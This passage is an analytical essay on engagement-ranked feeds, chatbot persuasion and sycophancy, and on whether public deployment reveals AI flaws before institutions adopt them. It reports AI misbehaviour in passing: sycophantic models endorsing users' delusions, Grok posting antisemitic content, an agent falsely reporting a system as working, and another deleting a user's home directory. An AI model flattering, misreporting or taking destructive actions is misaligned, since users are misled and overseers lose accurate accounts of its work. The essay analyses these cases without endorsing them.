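A platform that changes only a few votes can still matter in politics if it shifts them in the same direction. For example, half the voters in a country of 40 million voters might use one platform. If it leads one user in 200 to switch parties, all in the same direction, 100,000 votes move and the gap between the parties changes by 200,000, or half a percentage point. That could decide a close election, although 99.5% of users would vote as they would have anyway. The result would also affect people who never use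 the platform.

### How Facebook's feed came to reward anger

A typical recommender system predicts how likely a user is to like, share or comment on each available post. It multiplies each probability by a value that the company has chosen for that action, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. The same values apply to everyone, so a poor choice affects every user. More accurate predictions don't fix this, because if the values reward arguments, a better model will find more of them.

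In January 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted to strengthen ties between friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe internal documents that give another reason, which was that people were commenting and posting less. The *Wall Street Journal* article also gives the new point values:

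| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook adjusted these points according to how well the people involved knew each other. Without that adjustment, a holiday photo with 300 likes would earn 300 points, while a provocative post with 20 likes and 20 long, angry comments would earn 620.

Facebook's researchers soon found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

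Most users only scrolled through Facebook's feed, but publishers depended on it heavily. The local news site Topix lost 53% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. Publishers and political parties had never adopted Facebook's algorithm, but they reorganised their work around it because their audience was there, so Facebook's reach created a kind of integration depth.

The documents are good evidence that Facebook's staff believed the change was doing harm, but weaker evidence of how much harm it did. The Polish figure is one team's estimate, and BuzzFeed had itself lost traffic. Facebook replied that political divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. The change also had some benefits, since users found posts from close friends and relatives more meaningful.

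Central control lets a company fix a flaw quickly, but only if it is willing to. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days. Facebook could also have changed its point values at any time. In 2019, its data scientists proposed limiting posts that spread through long chains of reshares, and in spring 2020 the company removed part of the boost for such posts on civic and health topics. But Zuckerberg didn't want to extend this to other topics if it reduced engagement, according to an internal memo. Facebook announced wider tests only in August 2021, more than three and a half years after the original change.

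### What happened when researchers changed people's use?

Facebook's early growth provided a natural experiment because the site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used about 430,000 responses to a student health survey to compare colleges that had Facebook with colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). The economists estimated that this was about 22% of the effect of losing a job.

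Facebook didn't introduce its News Feed until September 2006, so ranking can't explain this result. The economists' evidence suggests that students felt worse because they compared themselves with their peers.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment in which some of about 1,700 American users were paid to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left were happier by 0.09 standard deviations and had less polarised views on policy, but they also knew less about the news. Allcott and a larger team later repeated the experiment with about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users before the 2020 election and found almost no effect on polarisation.

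In 2020, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also tested the feeds. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months. More than 20,000 users on each platform took part. People spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarisation and political attitudes didn't measurably change. A companion experiment removed reshared posts, which Facebook's staff had blamed for much of the anger. People saw much less political news, but again their attitudes stayed the same.

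*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Science*) reported larger effects on X, formerly Twitter. Working without the company's help, the researchers built software that used a language model to find posts hostile to the other party or to democracy, then moved those posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. After ten days, people's feelings towards the other party had changed by about two points on a 100-point scale, roughly as much as Americans' feelings had changed over three years. Seeing more hostile posts also made people sadder and angrier straight away.

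Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking. In 2023, they randomly assigned American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. The table shows the effect of switching feeds, in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already used:

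| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Found the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects, although that half of the experiment had about three times as many participants as the other half. This seems to be because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss an effect the algorithm has already had.

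The algorithm moved opinions to the right without measurably changing polarisation or party loyalty. Researchers who looked only for polarisation would have missed the change. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that party identity may take longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

The results may not apply to most users. Only 24% of participants were on the chronological feed at the start, and they had chosen it over X's default, so they may have reacted differently from a typical newcomer.

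### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they tested different things. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the ranking of hostile posts, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes the whole feed. In the Meta experiment, people on the chronological feed saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more content from untrustworthy sources, and the effects of such changes could have offset each other. Meta also took emergency measures against misinformation around the 2020 election, so the ranked feed may have been milder than usual.

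A randomised experiment can also miss effects on society as a whole. Suppose ranking makes political life ten points more hostile because parties learn to post insults, and each user's own ranked feed adds another point. Researchers who give some users a chronological feed will find an effect of only one point, because both groups still live in a country where parties post insults. If the Polish party's estimate was right, this is the kind of harm the Meta experiments couldn't measure.

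To measure the other ten points, researchers need whole communities that the platform hasn't reached. Braghieri and colleagues could use colleges that were still waiting for Facebook, but such groups disappeared as social media spread. Comparisons over time can't replace them, because smartphones, new television channels and economic crises arrived in the same years and could also have affected politics or mental health.

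The experiments were also short. A change too small to detect after seven weeks might grow over ten years, or people might get used to the feed and stop reacting to it, so we can't estimate the effect of a decade by scaling up the effect of seven weeks. The results therefore rule out large, quick effects of Facebook's ranking on individual users' polarisation in 2020, but provide little evidence about what years of ranking did to parties and newspapers.

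### Myanmar

The most serious accusation against Facebook concerns violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. In August 2017, after attacks by Rohingya militants, the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh.

A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that Myanmar's top generals should face investigation for genocide. The mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and described the company's response as slow and ineffective. It documented posts that dehumanised the Rohingya, including some by officials. It did not determine how far Facebook posts had led to real violence and called for an independent examination of this.

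The mission documented what people posted and Facebook's failure to remove it, but not how much of the hatred reached people through ranking. The army chief's accounts had millions of followers, who would have seen his posts on a chronological feed too. In *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Amnesty International argues that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred of the Rohingya. This is plausible because Facebook generally ranked engaging posts higher, but nobody has been able to compare Myanmar with a similar country where the feed was chronological.

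The 2018 change can't have caused the violence of August 2017, because Facebook introduced it five months later. But Facebook already ranked posts by predicted engagement before then. The army also had its own reasons and chain of command, and Myanmar had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before most of its people were online.

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that anti-refugee posts on Facebook predicted more attacks on refugees in German towns with more social media users. They used internet and Facebook outages to test whether the link was causal, and concluded that social media helped spread violence. Their results concern access to social media as a whole, so they don't isolate the effect of ranking either.

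Myanmar had only about 1% of Facebook's users, but they relied on the site to an unusual degree. According to the UN mission, Facebook was the internet for most of them. Someone who saw a false rumour there had few other places to check it, and Facebook had very few moderators who could read Burmese. In the formula for weekly harm, the number exposed was small by Facebook's standards, but the share who acted on what they saw without checking it may have been unusually high.

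### What have American juries decided?

In March 2026, two juries found against social media companies over harm to minors. In Los Angeles, jurors decided that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman known as Kaley, who said she had become addicted as a child. She won $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. The judge refused the companies a new trial in June, and Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). YouTube filed its own notice less than a week later, AP (2026) reports.

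On 24 March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about the risks its platforms posed to young users and ordered it to pay $375 million (KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026)). In August, a judge ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for young people's mental health. Meta says it will appeal both decisions. A separate New Mexico penalty of $25 billion concerns Meta's statements about privacy and hate speech, not harm to minors.

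A New Mexico judge used an analogy to pollution to explain his public nuisance ruling against Meta. *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes him as writing that the harm to children doesn't stay on Meta's platforms but moves to the rest of the internet and the real world. By his reasoning, the fault lies in the pursuit of engagement, and people who don't use the platforms may also be harmed.

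Neither verdict establishes that ranking harmed a generation of children. The Los Angeles jury decided one person's case, which might be far from typical, and the New Mexico jury decided whether Meta had misled people. American law largely shields platforms from responsibility for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The New Mexico judge didn't order Meta to change its recommendations, since that would probably conflict with the same law and with free speech. Meta says teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app.

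Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, but few have produced a verdict. The second Los Angeles trial ended in settlements before opening statements in November, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). In August, Meta agreed to pay more than $18 billion to settle with 52 attorneys general. Companies settle for many reasons, such as keeping executives off the witness stand, so the amount is a poor measure of the harm.

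### Can chatbots push everyone the same way?

A chatbot can influence opinion more directly than a feed because it can argue with each user. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. A conversation changed people's views considerably more than a short message written by the same model, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. Extra training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make its claims less accurate.

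The researchers told the models to persuade people, and the participants agreed to discuss politics. Most ChatGPT users instead ask for practical guidance, facts or help with writing. The study therefore shows what a developer, or someone who controlled a model's instructions, could do on purpose, but it doesn't measure how much ordinary use changes opinions.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) tested a writing assistant, which is closer to ordinary use. About 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested phrases in favour, and others had one that suggested phrases against. People's posts moved towards their assistant's side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards. Most didn't notice that the assistant was biased. If one model helps hundreds of millions of people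 with their emails, an unintended slant could shift their opinions in the same direction.

Chatbots can also have a version of Facebook's objective problem. Developers train models partly on which answers people prefer, and people like agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted that model more and rated its answers higher, so a company that follows its users' ratings would have a reason to keep the flaw.

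A sycophantic model reinforces what each user already believes, so it pushes different people in different directions. If it flatters both sides of an argument, it could drive them further apart without changing average opinion. A researcher looking for a shift in one direction, like the rightward shift that Gauthier and colleagues saw on X, would miss this effect.

Other evidence shows people's writing becoming more alike. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser gave story ideas from GPT-4 to some of about 300 writers. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as better on average, but those stories were more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha found that AI suggestions made Indian participants write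 more like Americans.

Chatbots have already affected the wording of published research. Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-Assisted Writing in Biomedical Publications through Excess Vocabulary*, examined over 15 million abstracts and found a sudden rise in words that chatbots favour. They estimated that people had used language models on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. Similar wording does little harm to a medical abstract, but if everyone in a field asks the same model what to study, the field may neglect whatever the model doesn't suggest. The vocabulary data don't show whether that is happening.

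### How chatbots differ from feeds

People mostly choose what to ask a chatbot, while a social media feed selects posts for them. Someone who never asks about politics may never encounter a chatbot's political bias, but X's algorithm showed political posts to people who had opened the app for football. Asking may also make people more trusting, because someone who asks a question usually wants to believe the answer, whereas a reader can dismiss an angry post as one stranger's opinion.

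Chatbots also have no shared feed. An outrageous answer stays in one conversation unless the user copies it elsewhere, so parties and publishers can't compete for attention there by provoking replies, as Polish parties did in response to Facebook's point values. But companies try to get their products and pages into chatbots' answers. If chatbots replace search engines, publishers could come to depend on them as they once depended on Facebook.

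Private conversations make a flaw harder to see from outside. Comment counts were public, so Peretti could see that divisive posts were outperforming others. People outside OpenAI can check whether ChatGPT's advice to a billion people has become slightly more flattering or partisan only by asking it test questions.

Researchers also have no comparison group like the colleges that were still waiting for Facebook, because ChatGPT became available in most of the world at once. A developer could create one by giving a new model to some randomly chosen towns several months before others. That would slow the model's release, but it could reveal effects on whole communities that an experiment on scattered users would miss.

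## Does mass consumer use expose flaws before AI is deeply integrated?

Developers usually release a new chatbot widely, rather than trying it in a few towns first, and learn from what users find. This could be a safeguard. If the public discovers a model's flaws while people mostly use it for emails and recipes, the developer can fix them before hospitals and government agencies depend on it.

### Why the public finds what testers miss

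Suppose a flaw appears in one of every million messages. Testers who send 10,000 messages have about a 1% chance of seeing it. ChatGPT's users, who were sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, would encounter it about 18,000 times a week.

Users also do things that testers don't think of. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the developers evidently hadn't expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations.

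OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. According to *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to arrive in a single jump. It therefore treated its early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant, and at first withheld GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. It thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from how people use the current one, and that releasing each system also gives society time to adapt.

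Wide release suits OpenAI's business, so the company has an interest in believing that mass consumer use exposes flaws before AI is deeply integrated. But it doesn't claim that every model should go to everyone. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might test it in a secure setting or limit it to trusted users.

In a related argument, Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give an AI system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less critical settings. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. Self-driving cars went through a similar process, which took over two decades because safety limited how much each round of testing could expand.

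The robot's flaw is obvious and shows up on a simple errand. Consumer use of a chatbot is a good test of whether it is ready for a hospital only if the flaws that matter there also show up at home.

### What has to happen for a warning to work

Consumer use protects an institution from a flaw only if the flaw appears there, somebody notices it and traces it to the model, the news reaches the institution, and the institution hasn't already integrated the model. If each of these four conditions has an independent 80% chance of being met, all four are met only 41% of the time.

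In the heart drug example, few members of the public ask for the maximum dose, and most of those who do can't tell that the answer is ten times too high. A pharmacist who asks out of curiosity would notice, but she might take it for a one-off mistake. Even if she posts about it, the hospital may not see the post.

A model can also change while an institution is still evaluating it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT. A hospital that spent that year watching how GPT-4o behaved in public would have been watching several different versions. It could insist on a version that doesn't change, but then it would have to arrange for any fixes.

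### Why users first approved of a sycophantic model

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 met the first two conditions within days, although OpenAI's own trial had missed the flaw.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. It had also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this type of training, the developer's system scores a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

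OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how much they used it. A flattering model can do well on all of these. A larger trial of the same kind would have measured users' approval more precisely but probably still missed the problem.

After the full release, many users complained that ChatGPT had become excessively agreeable and even supported delusions and destructive ideas (VentureBeat, 2025). Complaints can draw attention to a behaviour that average ratings hide because most people like it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a small share of unhappy users produced many complaints.

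The episode also changed how OpenAI tests its models, which is good evidence for the early-warning argument. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also realised how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

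But the early complaints didn't reveal everything. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy responds to a later *New York Times* article about people who spiralled after conversations with a chatbot. In September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "AI psychosis" and other harms from sycophancy had surprised most observers. The rollback didn't end sycophancy either. Cheng and colleagues later found milder forms of it in 11 leading models.

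### Grok and the American government

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a better test than the GPT-4o update of whether institutions heed a warning. The American government was about to adopt Grok, whereas no large institution was waiting to see how the GPT-4o update turned out.

On 7 July 2025, xAI changed the code behind the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

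The public saw the flaw immediately, but its cause was less clear. Czopek (2025) points out in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had just told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. According to Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler*, xAI blamed a code update that had accidentally brought back old instructions, and said this was unrelated to the underlying language model. But Maginative quotes a post in which Musk said he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, and blamed "garbage" in the foundation model.

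A government buyer needs to know whether the fault was in the instructions for X or in the model. A government version with different instructions might be free of a fault in the instructions, but it would probably share a fault in the model.

Fortune (2025) reports that the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million on 14 July, six days after xAI disabled the chatbot. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received similar contracts, all to develop AI agents for military work. The Pentagon had presumably made most of its decision before the posts appeared.

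The General Services Administration (GSA) seems to have hesitated. Futurism's *Dampened Enthusiasm*, summarising reporting by *Wired*, says that GSA leaders still wanted Grok a week after the posts, but that staff were told to drop it just before the agency was to announce a partnership with xAI. The official reason is unclear, though *Wired* cites internal documents and employees who linked the decision to the posts. On 25 September, GSA (2025) announced that federal agencies could use Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per organisation. Its deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had come the month before, so if the posts were the reason, they delayed xAI by a matter of weeks.

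Grok caused another scandal in early January 2026, when people used it to make sexualised images of others without their consent. Senator Warren's office cites a *New York Times* report that Grok flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Britain's online safety regulator announced an investigation, according to WYSU (2026). On 12 January, days after the outcry began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network.

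Six weeks later, xAI agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) explains that Anthropic's Claude had been the only model in those systems, and that the Pentagon might soon need a replacement. Anthropic had refused to allow Claude's use for "all lawful purposes" because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. xAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard. The Pentagon therefore had a strong reason to want Grok that was unrelated to its reliability.

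Grok didn't appear on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI website, until about the end of August. But Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that ChatGPT launched there on the same day, so the images probably didn't cause the delay.

The Pentagon may have had good reasons to go ahead. The image scandal was partly about what xAI let the public do with an image tool, which matters little to someone drafting a contract. The department may also have tested Grok privately. Still, there is no public sign that either scandal slowed the department. Hospitals and banks might be more careful, since patients and customers can sue them.

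### What consumers can't see

Some flaws appear only when a model has tools, permission to act and hours to work. A chatbot that only answers questions can't order the wrong drug, however many people use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed failures that tests had missed, and that the company paused access until it had added safeguards. OpenAI presents this as support for iterative deployment, but the failures were found through use by a small, monitored group, not by the public. Some agents have caused harm during testing, before the public could use them.

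More consumers are now using agents, so the public may begin to find such flaws, but users can't always tell what an agent has done. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Reddit user whose agent repeatedly claimed that a system was connected and working when it had never set up an essential part. Other failures are easier to notice, as when another user found that an agent had deleted their entire home directory.

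Specialised versions of an AI may have different instructions, documents and tools from the public app, and a flaw in any of these won't show up in the public app. The Gemini on GenAI.mil, for example, is a version for the department that can handle some sensitive information. Some systems, such as Epic's sepsis model, have no public version.

Slow harms are hard to see because their causes are hard to identify. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to be like transport and others to be like social media. When a vehicle fails, investigators can usually trace the accident to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. Early warning works much better for the uses of AI that are like transport.

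### Can researchers find warnings in Reddit posts?

Users' complaints are a useful warning only if someone can find the important ones. The main public records of AI failures are incident databases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has used language models to catalogue over 17,000 incidents from international news. The volunteer-driven AI Incident Database has over 1,600 reports from the news, industry and academic work. Both mostly record incidents that someone has already written about, so they can miss harms that no journalist has covered.

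Rowe and colleagues tried to find harms sooner by looking directly at what users write. The team, all working at Google, collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out about 575,000 that described harms from AI or worries about it, summarised them and sorted them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The team didn't give the model a list of known harms, so it could form categories that experts hadn't thought of.

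One of these was grief at losing an AI companion, which appeared in about 8,500 posts. The number of such posts jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because users protested, and the number jumped again in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. Withdrawing a consumer model becomes harder once people are attached to it, but the early-warning argument depends on developers being able to do so easily.

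Rowe and colleagues say the effects of these changes were visible in their data within days, far sooner than incident reports could show them. But they were looking back at events they already knew about, and a jump in August 2025 is easier to recognise when you know GPT-5 came out that month. They haven't shown that their method would have alerted anyone at the time, or that users' worries reliably predict real harm.

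In a check of 50 posts the filter had labelled as AI harms and 50 it had rejected, 30% of the harm labels were wrong. The filter missed only one harm among the rejected posts, so the study reports that it finds 97% of harms. But it rejected about 5.1 million posts in all. If one in 50 of those was a harm, the filter missed roughly 100,000 harms and found about 80%. One missed post is too little evidence for a precise estimate, but 97% is probably too high.

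Even a perfect filter could find only what people post. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Over 70% of the posts concern harm to the person writing, and 45% include ordinary frustration with a product. The categories did not include concentration of power, for example, because few people post about it. A patient given the wrong dose by hospital software would probably not appear either, because she wouldn't know that AI was involved.

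### Should institutions wait?

If consumers will eventually find a flaw, a hospital can avoid it by waiting, but it gives up any benefits in the meantime. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this choice mathematically. In the model, a technology is either good or harmful, and nobody knows which at first. People learn by using it more widely and by letting time pass. Wider use is risky because nobody can reverse it. Some side effects appear only after enough time, however widely people use the technology.

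A group of hospitals, for instance, might be considering the ordering software from the heart drug example. Once the group connects the software, it can't disconnect it until the end of the second year. There is a 90% chance that the software is sound and saves $10 million a year, and a 10% chance that it has a flaw that costs $60 million a year, including the harm to patients. Connecting it everywhere now has an expected gain of $3 million a year, or $6 million over the two years.

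If the group instead waits a year and consumer use is certain to reveal any flaw, it will connect only sound software, for an expected gain of $9 million. If consumer use has only a one-in-three chance of revealing a flaw, the expected gain falls to $5 million. With these numbers, waiting is better only if consumers have more than a 50% chance of finding the flaw.

The group could also connect 5% of its hospitals in the first year and check every dose. If that were certain to reveal a flaw, the expected gain would be nearly $9 million, even without consumer use.

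This gradual approach resembles the policy that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend for a regulator overseeing a firm that gains more than society if the technology succeeds, or loses less if it fails. The firm may also know more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator caps how far the firm may expand the technology in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives, setting it at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. The firm can still go slower if it learns something worrying. Because the firm is keener to expand than society is, its caution is a good sign that society would want to slow down too.

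The model treats scale as a single number, so it doesn't distinguish between adding a million chatbot users and adding one hospital that orders drugs automatically. It also assumes that nobody can scale the technology back. This is wrong for a hosted chatbot, which the developer can restore to an earlier version, but more accurate for a hospital that has reorganised its pharmacy around the technology. It therefore makes more sense to limit how fast integration deepens than how fast consumer reach grows.

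### Who has to act on a warning?

Institutions could avoid some of these failures if they had a duty to respond to warnings. In a February letter, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked the Pentagon what it had determined about preventing incidents like Grok's in its own use. This duty would require an institution to answer that question in writing before it adopts a model or gives it more authority.

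The hospital in the heart drug example couldn't answer unless the developer helped it find out which versions gave the wrong dose, when the problem began, and whether the cause was in the model's weights or the chatbot's instructions. Developers have begun to disclose more. xAI published Grok's new system prompt after the July posts, and OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

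The hospital would also need an up-to-date list of its AI systems, which is hard to keep if doctors use chatbots on their own phones. Somebody would have to check each warning against the list and have the authority to switch off the ordering software. That person shouldn't be the one who wanted to buy the software. Staff would also need a way to order drugs by hand, or switching off the software could do more harm than the flaw.

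If the hospital paused the software after every complaint, it would never get to use it, and stopping a system that works can hurt patients. Checking a warning takes little effort, so the hospital could check any report of a repeatable error in the models it uses, but stop the software only if it can't quickly rule out an effect on its own orders.

The duty would also have to cover cases where no warning comes. If ChatGPT's users never complain about the heart drug, the hospital has learned very little and would still have to test the ordering software on its own past cases.

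## Does slow institutional adoption mean that harm grows slowly?

A hospital that tests ordering software on its own past cases, trains its staff and keeps a fallback may need years to adopt it. If most hospitals, banks and government agencies are this careful, it is tempting to conclude that AI can't do much harm for years either. The argument has three steps:

1. AI affects the world when people use it, not when somebody invents it.
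2. Consequential uses of AI spread slowly, because of safety concerns, regulation and the time organisations need to change how they work.
3. Serious harm from AI will therefore spread slowly too.

The conclusion follows from the first two steps only if serious harm comes solely from uses that institutions have to adopt. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend recent scholarship, reads Narayanan and Kapoor as making a similar argument, that much more innovation and diffusion must happen before AI poses a risk of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the first two steps, but they don't accept the conclusion for some kinds of harm.

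### Why consequential uses spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is electricity. They cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, electric generators were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

Factory owners found that electricity alone didn't make factories much more efficient. The large gains came only after they redesigned whole factories around production lines. They also had to find new ways to control production, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained people. Nobody knew in advance which arrangements would work, so they had to experiment.

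But the 40 years refer to productivity, a benefit. Some of electricity's harms came much sooner. In New York, overhead power lines were killing people by the late 1880s, long before most factory owners had redesigned their factories.

The essay's other main evidence concerns decisions about individuals. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of predictive optimisation, in which an organisation makes decisions about people by predicting their futures. For example, a court may predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, and a child welfare agency may predict whether a child is at risk of maltreatment. Most of these uses rely on decades-old statistical methods, usually regression, with a fairly small number of factors chosen by hand. More complex machine learning is rare, and the researchers found no use of modern methods such as transformers, the design behind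 today's language models.

Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason institutions adopt AI slowly, because it is hard to predict how a complex model will behave in every situation. Their example is Epic's sepsis model, though that was a fairly simple formula. Regulation adds to the delay, such as the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's rules for high-risk AI.

This is good evidence that new methods spread slowly, but weaker evidence that harm does. The older statistical tools have spread widely, and a judge who relies on a crude formula can still wrongly keep someone in jail.

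### Do the boldest adopters set the pace?

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative organisations, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. It considers the list of 50 applications a relic of the 2010s, when AI meant specialised tools that only an institution could adopt. Language models are so general that doctors and lawyers have adopted them without waiting for their institutions. The group cites a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

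The group also argues that the time people spend using AI doesn't show how much it matters. In April 2025, several news outlets reported that the US government might have used a chatbot to work out its new tariffs, because the calculation matched recommendations from four popular models. The government denied it. If the reports were right, a single session with a chatbot could have affected trade with dozens of countries.

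The AI Futures Project considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important adopters. AI companies face little regulation and are skilled at using their own models, so they can apply a new model to AI research immediately. The group expects this to make AI far more capable comparatively quickly, however slowly more cautious industries adopt it. It accepts that factories face higher barriers.

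The group cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because much of it is classified and armed forces compete in unusual ways. Their argument is therefore no reassurance about systems such as Maven, which the Pentagon uses to identify possible targets.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan debate a more precise version of the same objection. Cotra, known for her forecasts of AI progress, argues that AI will take over every last job only when the most conservative adopters accept it, but that the first explosive harm could come sooner. She worries most about illegitimate uses, because regulation and people's preferences do less to hold them back.

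Suppose that 990 of 1,000 hospitals wait ten years to connect the ordering software from the heart drug example, and ten connect it now. Adoption is only 1%, but patients at those ten hospitals are already exposed. Harm can begin as soon as the boldest hospitals connect the software, but its size depends on whether it can spread beyond them. A wrong dose mostly affects the hospital that gives it, whereas an attacker with one good tool can break into thousands of organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect a country that adopts AI carelessly to suffer most of the resulting accidents itself.

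Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that reckless companies usually win. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, has done well with self-driving cars. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. But they acknowledge that steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once sacrificed safety to compete, because the harm fell on other people. Regulation can end this kind of competition, but in those industries it came only after many workers and passengers had died.

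### Access is not diffusion

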